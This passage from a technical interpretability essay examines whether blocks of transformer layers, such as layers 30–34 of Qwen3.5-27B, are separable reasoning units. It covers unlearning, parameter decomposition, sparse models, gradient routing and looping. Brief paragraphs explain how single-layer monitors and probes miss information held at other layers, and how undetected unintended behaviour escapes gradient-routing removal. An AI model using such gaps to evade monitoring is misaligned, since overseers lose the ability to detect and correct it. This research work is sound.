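There is some evidence that tasks share components in larger models too. Makou and colleagues cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who studied written-out reasoning in Llama-2 7B and found that heads chosen for one kind of subtask kept over 90% accuracy on the others. They also cite Mondorf and colleagues (2025), who found both shared and task-specific components for different ways of editing a string of characters. These studies compared whole components, which can miss large differences in the connections between them. Chen and colleagues found circuits that shared 64% of their components but only 4.1% of their edges.

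### Circuits for mathematical operations

A model that writes formulas should be a good place to look for units dedicated to individual mathematical operations. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that receives numerical data and writes a formula to fit it, such as x_1 + sin(x_2). They searched its six-layer encoder, the part that processes the data, for the components needed to produce each of eight operations. Using several search settings, they found 28 circuits, of which 13 passed all their tests. Each of these 13 reproduced the model's behaviour and contained no unnecessary components, and the rest of the model could not reproduce that behaviour without it.

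Circuits for the same operation shared most of their components, and van Breda and Acar conclude that different operations have distinct circuits. The logarithm circuits overlapped least with the others, but the model was also poor at logarithms.

The "distinct" circuits could hardly be separate units, whatever their exact overlap, because each contained 40–78% of the encoder's 117 components. One sine circuit had 57 components and one cosine circuit had 61, so random sets of those sizes would share about 30 on average. A circuit for powers had 88, so it must share at least 32 with that cosine circuit.

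Related operations did not have especially similar circuits either. The circuits for sine, cosine and tangent resembled each other no more than they resembled those for addition or powers. The circuits also used early and late layers about equally, so the results don't support assigning any of these operations to a particular run of layers.

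## What this means for finding and changing reasoning in a model

A higher score after repeating a range of layers, or a peak in a patching curve, is not enough evidence for choosing that range to strengthen, study or remove a model's reasoning. Six tests together would make a strong case that a block of layers is a separable functional unit. Their order matters, because looking for the borders of an effect is useless if the effect is only luck or better formatting.

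### Six tests for a claimed reasoning block

A block claimed to be a functional unit must have a larger effect than other blocks of the same length. A 64-layer model has only 60 blocks of five consecutive layers, so researchers can test them all. Comparing the claimed block with its neighbours shows whether the effect is specific to that block or shared by the region around it, and comparing it with random sets of five scattered layers shows whether the layers need to be consecutive.

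The gain also has to appear on a large enough set of fresh questions. Suppose repeating a block corrects 8% of a model's answers and spoils 5%, for a net gain of 3 points. The standard error of that gain on n questions is about √(0.13/n), so it takes roughly 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the gain from zero.

The next thing to check is the format of the answers, which accounted for the gains that Westerhoff and colleagues could reproduce in their study of layer programs. The gain has to persist when the prompt includes a worked example, when the model has more room to answer, and when the options are reordered.

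If a block of layers performs a specific function, removing it should hurt performance on that function much more than on equally hard tasks with answers of similar length. Removing other blocks with the same number of layers shows how much of the damage comes from connecting layers that were not adjacent before.

The next test moves one border at a time by one layer in either direction. For layers 30–34, the variants are 29–34, 31–34, 30–33 and 30–35. If Ng's recipe argument is right, all four should lose most of the gain.

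The hardest test is whether the block depends on components outside it. Researchers can remove one earlier component's contribution only from the block's input, as Csordás, Manning and Potts did for single layers, and measure the effect on the task. If the same few components matter for every question of that type, the block comes close to being self-contained. Researchers can also keep the block intact and replace the updates of the other middle layers with their averages. If the model does all its arithmetic inside the block, it should still calculate correctly.

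### Layers 30 to 34 of Qwen3.5-27B

These five layers are the core reasoning unit that dnhkng proposed after the second search. The table compares the published evidence with the six tests:

| Test | Evidence for layers 30–34 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Other blocks of the same length | All of them on 32 questions, only the most promising on 259; no random sets of layers | Partly run |
| Fresh questions | 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social situations | Run, with a gain on both |
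| Answer format | None reported | Not run |
| Harm to other tasks | None reported beyond the two tasks used in the search | Not run |
| Borders moved by one layer | Both borders moved inwards at once on fresh questions; other shifts on the 32 search questions | Partly run |
| Components outside the block | None reported | Not run |

Other layers compare better with the proposed unit, layers 30 to 34, than the final ranking suggests. In the search, the best single block for EQ-Bench was layers 29 to 33, which gained 0.0975 on EQ-Bench and 0.0644 in arithmetic. Running layer 10 three times gained more in arithmetic, 0.0774. Repeating three separate layers outside the unit, around 19, 43 and 51, gained 0.1152 over both tests. Selection from many candidates inflated all these gains, so they don't show that any of the alternatives is as good as the proposed unit.

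dnhkng retested the scattered combination on the larger question sets. It gained at most 0.1179 there, because a larger gain would have displaced layers 31 to 33 from the final table. A gain of 0.11 would mean that using consecutive layers hardly matters, while a gain of 0.01 would mean that it matters a great deal, but the article doesn't give the figure.

The evidence on borders is also mixed. Without the layer at each end, the remaining layers (31 to 33) kept 94% of the total gain and 74% of the arithmetic gain. The missing arithmetic gain amounts to less than one question in 120. However, badly formatted answers from the unmodified model could have added a similar amount to every configuration's gain and hidden a real border.

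The evidence so far supports repeating these layers as a simple way to raise two scores, but it doesn't show that they form a unit. Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. dnhkng has published a version of the model with layers 30 to 34 repeated, so anyone can test it on standard benchmarks in other subjects and check the format of its answers.

### When a chosen range is not separable

Unlearning, or making a model lose some knowledge or ability, is a practical test of whether ranges of layers are separate functional units. If the knowledge or ability is in a separable block of layers, changing that block should remove it and leave everything else unchanged.

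Removal can damage other abilities even when the chosen layers clearly matter for the target. In Llama 3.1 and 3.2, causal tracing found that the effect of MLP outputs at the last token of a subject's name peaked in the bottom layers. But *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that editing those layers significantly harmed the models' general capabilities. The researchers instead edited middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the prompt was largest. Early layers process every text, so other abilities can depend on them even when a fact depends on them heavily.

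*KUDA* (2026) reports a better result for tracing. Unlearning worked best in layers whose MLPs had a large causal effect, while at some other layers it failed to remove the knowledge and severely harmed the model. The layers with large effects were not always next to each other. The researchers still recommend changing consecutive layers, because skipping the ones in between might make the model unstable. This recommendation isn't evidence that the knowledge is stored in consecutive layers.

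Choosing which layers to change can also help. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes ablating each layer in turn, selecting the ones that most affect the unwanted answer, and training only those. It reports that this causes less collateral damage than changing the whole model, and that the changes better survive quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory. If weights round to the nearest 0.1, a change from 0.42 to 0.44 disappears, while a change from 0.42 to 0.52 remains. Concentrating the changes in a few layers can therefore be useful regardless of where the knowledge is stored, much as factual edits can work in layers where tracing finds little.

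The target may also survive outside the edited layers. *FIT to Forget* (2026) makes this argument against very narrow edits, on the grounds that the knowledge can be spread over several layers and remain recoverable. Its own method ranks the layers again for each request and updates a chosen percentage of them. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) goes further and spreads each edit over all the layers from the first to the last. If the edit still has to change the model's vector by δ, layer l of L makes a change of

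δ / (L − l + 1)

When ten layers are left, the next one makes a tenth of the remaining change, and the last layer makes all that remains. These designs reflect what their developers believe about where knowledge is, so they are weaker evidence than a measurement of what survives.

*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports removing several concepts from small models one after another. In Qwen2-0.5B, removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower lowered its probability from about 95% to 0.01%. After two other concepts were removed, the probability had risen to 0.8%. The model was still very unlikely to state the fact, but a check straight after the first removal would have overstated how completely the fact had been removed.

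A monitor that watches one range of layers has a related weakness. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) studies an edit with a mathematical guarantee at a single layer. The edit removes the directions that best distinguish the forgotten data from the rest. A linear probe at that layer can then explain at most

t / (1 + t)

of the variance between the two groups, where t measures the gap between their averages that the edit left behind. If t is 0.25, the limit is 20%. The guarantee doesn't cover any other layer, and probes at earlier layers could still detect a trigger that no longer affected the output.

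That result is partly inevitable, because changing a layer's weights can't alter what earlier layers have already computed. It also shows only that information survives, not that the model still uses it. Even so, it means that finding nothing at one layer doesn't rule out finding something at another. A monitor that reads the residual stream after layer 34 can detect results from earlier layers that are still there, but it misses everything computed later. A monitor that reads only what layers 30 to 34 add also misses results that earlier layers wrote.

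### Dividing the weights instead of the layers

Researchers can also divide a model by its weights. Parameter decomposition writes the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one part with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) whether the second part is kept, halved or removed, so the second part is unimportant for that input.

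Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in 2025, splits a model into parts that each have their own value for every weight, so one part could combine weights from layers 5, 30 and 48. Apollo Research reports that APD largely recovered the individual mechanisms in three kinds of toy network, including one whose computations were spread over two layers. However, it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. It also needs a lot of memory, because each part is as large as the model. Splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 parts would require storing 670 billion numbers.

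Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced this cost by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W ≈ u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent computation in superposition. Small trained networks estimate the importance g of each piece for the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece can therefore shrink by any amount if g = 0 but not at all if g = 1. A penalty on g keeps the number of important pieces small.

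Each piece belongs to one matrix, so researchers have to group the pieces that matter for the same inputs. In a toy network with 100 inputs and 25 neurons in each of two layers, the method found the weights for each input across both layers. It also worked on a three-layer version, which APD had struggled with. Bushnaq and his co-authors already knew how the pieces should be grouped in these networks, but they would not know this for a language model.

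The toy results also leave some doubt about what counts as a mechanism. In the one-layer version of this network, APD divided the MLP's output weights into about 100 parts, one for each input, while the newer method treated them as a single large component. Bushnaq and his co-authors think a badly chosen setting led APD to the wrong answer. But Bhagat and colleagues' findings about this network's residual connection make the correct answer less obvious than it had seemed.

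Researchers have since applied the method to small language models. Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy induction model and found pieces of GPT-2 small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches during training for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, which makes pieces that matter harder to miss.

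VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Some groups of pieces crossed layers, such as one that responds to left angled brackets and has pieces in the attention parts of layers 1 and 2. In a prompt where the model had to close such a bracket, two MLP pieces were especially important, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3. Removing just one lowered the probability of the right token from 54.7% to 15.8% or 24.3%, depending on which was removed, and removing both lowered it to 4.6%. A four-layer model is too shallow to show whether larger models contain long, compact blocks, but VPD could find such a block without assuming in advance that it exists.

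The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that mattered for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The pieces labelled unimportant are also not always safe to remove. After a 20-step search for a harmful combination of removals, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, they differed by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, since small amounts of interference between circuits can add up in a carefully chosen combination, but they think much better results are possible.

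Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing what one piece in layer 2 writes so that the model completes emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning of a small added matrix on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. They had deliberately picked a task that seemed to have its own pieces, so most edits would probably be harder. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon participant fine-tuned the same model and got better results after switching to a single piece labelled as exclusively German.

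In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That seems optimistic, given the results against harmful combinations and the size of Qwen3.5-27B, which is about 400 times as large as the model they decomposed. But a good decomposition of Qwen would help greatly to settle the dispute about it, because researchers could list the pieces the model needs for arithmetic and count how many are in layers 30 to 34.

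### Models with few connections

Developers can also train a model so that its circuits are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most weights to zero throughout training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

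In the circuit for quotation marks, two neurons in layer 0 detect that a string has opened and whether its opening mark is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 then finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, few enough to draw in full, but its two steps are ten layers apart. So a circuit can be easy to separate from the rest of a model without occupying a run of consecutive layers.

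The separation isn't complete, because 32 of the 41 connections that this circuit's main components have serve other purposes. But Gao and colleagues understood some circuits well enough to predict how the model would fail. For example, another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did choose the wrong closing brackets on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

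Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, together with mappings that translate activations between each sparse model and the ordinary model. Changing one quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and applying the translated change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar attempt on another task had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

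### Deciding in advance where a model learns something

Gradient routing leaves the model dense but controls which weights learn from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on children's stories and tried to confine what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons in certain layers. They directed most of the learning from those stories into the extra neurons, then deleted them after training. A little further training on the other stories repaired the damage.

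The method was most useful when only some of the forest stories had labels. It then removed the ability better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, because the extra neurons also absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. Cloud and colleagues also applied the method to a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters.

They also used the method for steering, changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. In a 20-layer model, they directed learning about the word "California" into the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Adding a single number to that coordinate then made the model write about California. The direction for California is the same across those 13 layers only because training put it there.

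Later versions, which are probably the best examples of language models with removable abilities, cover the whole depth of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that controlling learning in all layers confined knowledge more effectively than the earlier approach, which used only some of them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds removable modules to the MLP in every layer. Its models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the separation improved with size. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the data when all the data had labels, and far better when only some of it did.

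This approach requires developers to decide what should be separable before or during training, and to have at least some labelled examples. That is easier for biology articles than for reasoning, which nearly every kind of text involves to some degree. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, by adding two sets of weights, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector finds unintended behaviour in an example, training updates only the second set on that example, at double strength. Unintended behaviour that the detector never recognises could still end up in the first set.

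### Training a block to run more than once

The most direct way to get a layer block that can run repeatedly is to train one. *From Growing to Looping* compares two ways of doing this. A looped model runs the same layers several times throughout training. A grown model starts shallow, and developers deepen it during training by copying middle layers, which then learn separately. The table shows results for models of the same width. "Layer runs" counts repetitions, and the reasoning exercises are short tasks such as copying words or tracking the values of variables.

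| Model | Different layers | Layer runs | Knowledge questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Standard, half the layers | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| All 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Middle 4 of 12 layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

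The last two rows come close to testing Ng's prediction about looped models, because the two models have the same number of distinct layers and apply layers the same number of times. Looping only the middle layers worked better on knowledge and word problems, while looping everything was slightly better on the reasoning exercises. This mostly supports Ng's advice not to repeat the outer layers, but it doesn't test Ng's proposal for several separate loops.

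Both looped models take about as much computation to run as the standard 24-layer model, but they do worse on knowledge and much worse on word problems. Their advantage is that they store half as many layers. The grown model did better than the standard one in all three columns with about 80% of the training computation, but it doesn't save any memory.

Growing also made the middle layers more reusable. Running a middle block of four layers again after training, without changing any weights, as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on one word-copying exercise. The standard model rarely benefited. One extra run gave most of the improvement, two usually gave the best score, and more than two often lowered it.

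The grown model also developed a pattern that repeats every four layers, the same length as the blocks used to grow it. In each group of four, one layer uses the outputs of most earlier layers, so training can produce regular divisions in the stack. Swapping layers in the middle of the grown model did little harm, so its blocks can be reused but aren't indivisible units. A model that looped its whole stack of four layers was much more sensitive to swaps.

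The researchers then trained the grown model in a final phase with more mathematical text, during which it learned to repeat one block. Without repetition, it scored 13.3% on grade-school mathematics and 52.6% on the reasoning exercises. Repeating layers 8 to 11 raised the scores to 17.4% and 54.8%, and repeating layers 12 to 15 raised them to 15.5% and 56.6%. The two blocks differ by only about two points on each test, which may be noise. If the differences are real, the best block to repeat depends on the task, even in a model whose training favours reusable blocks.
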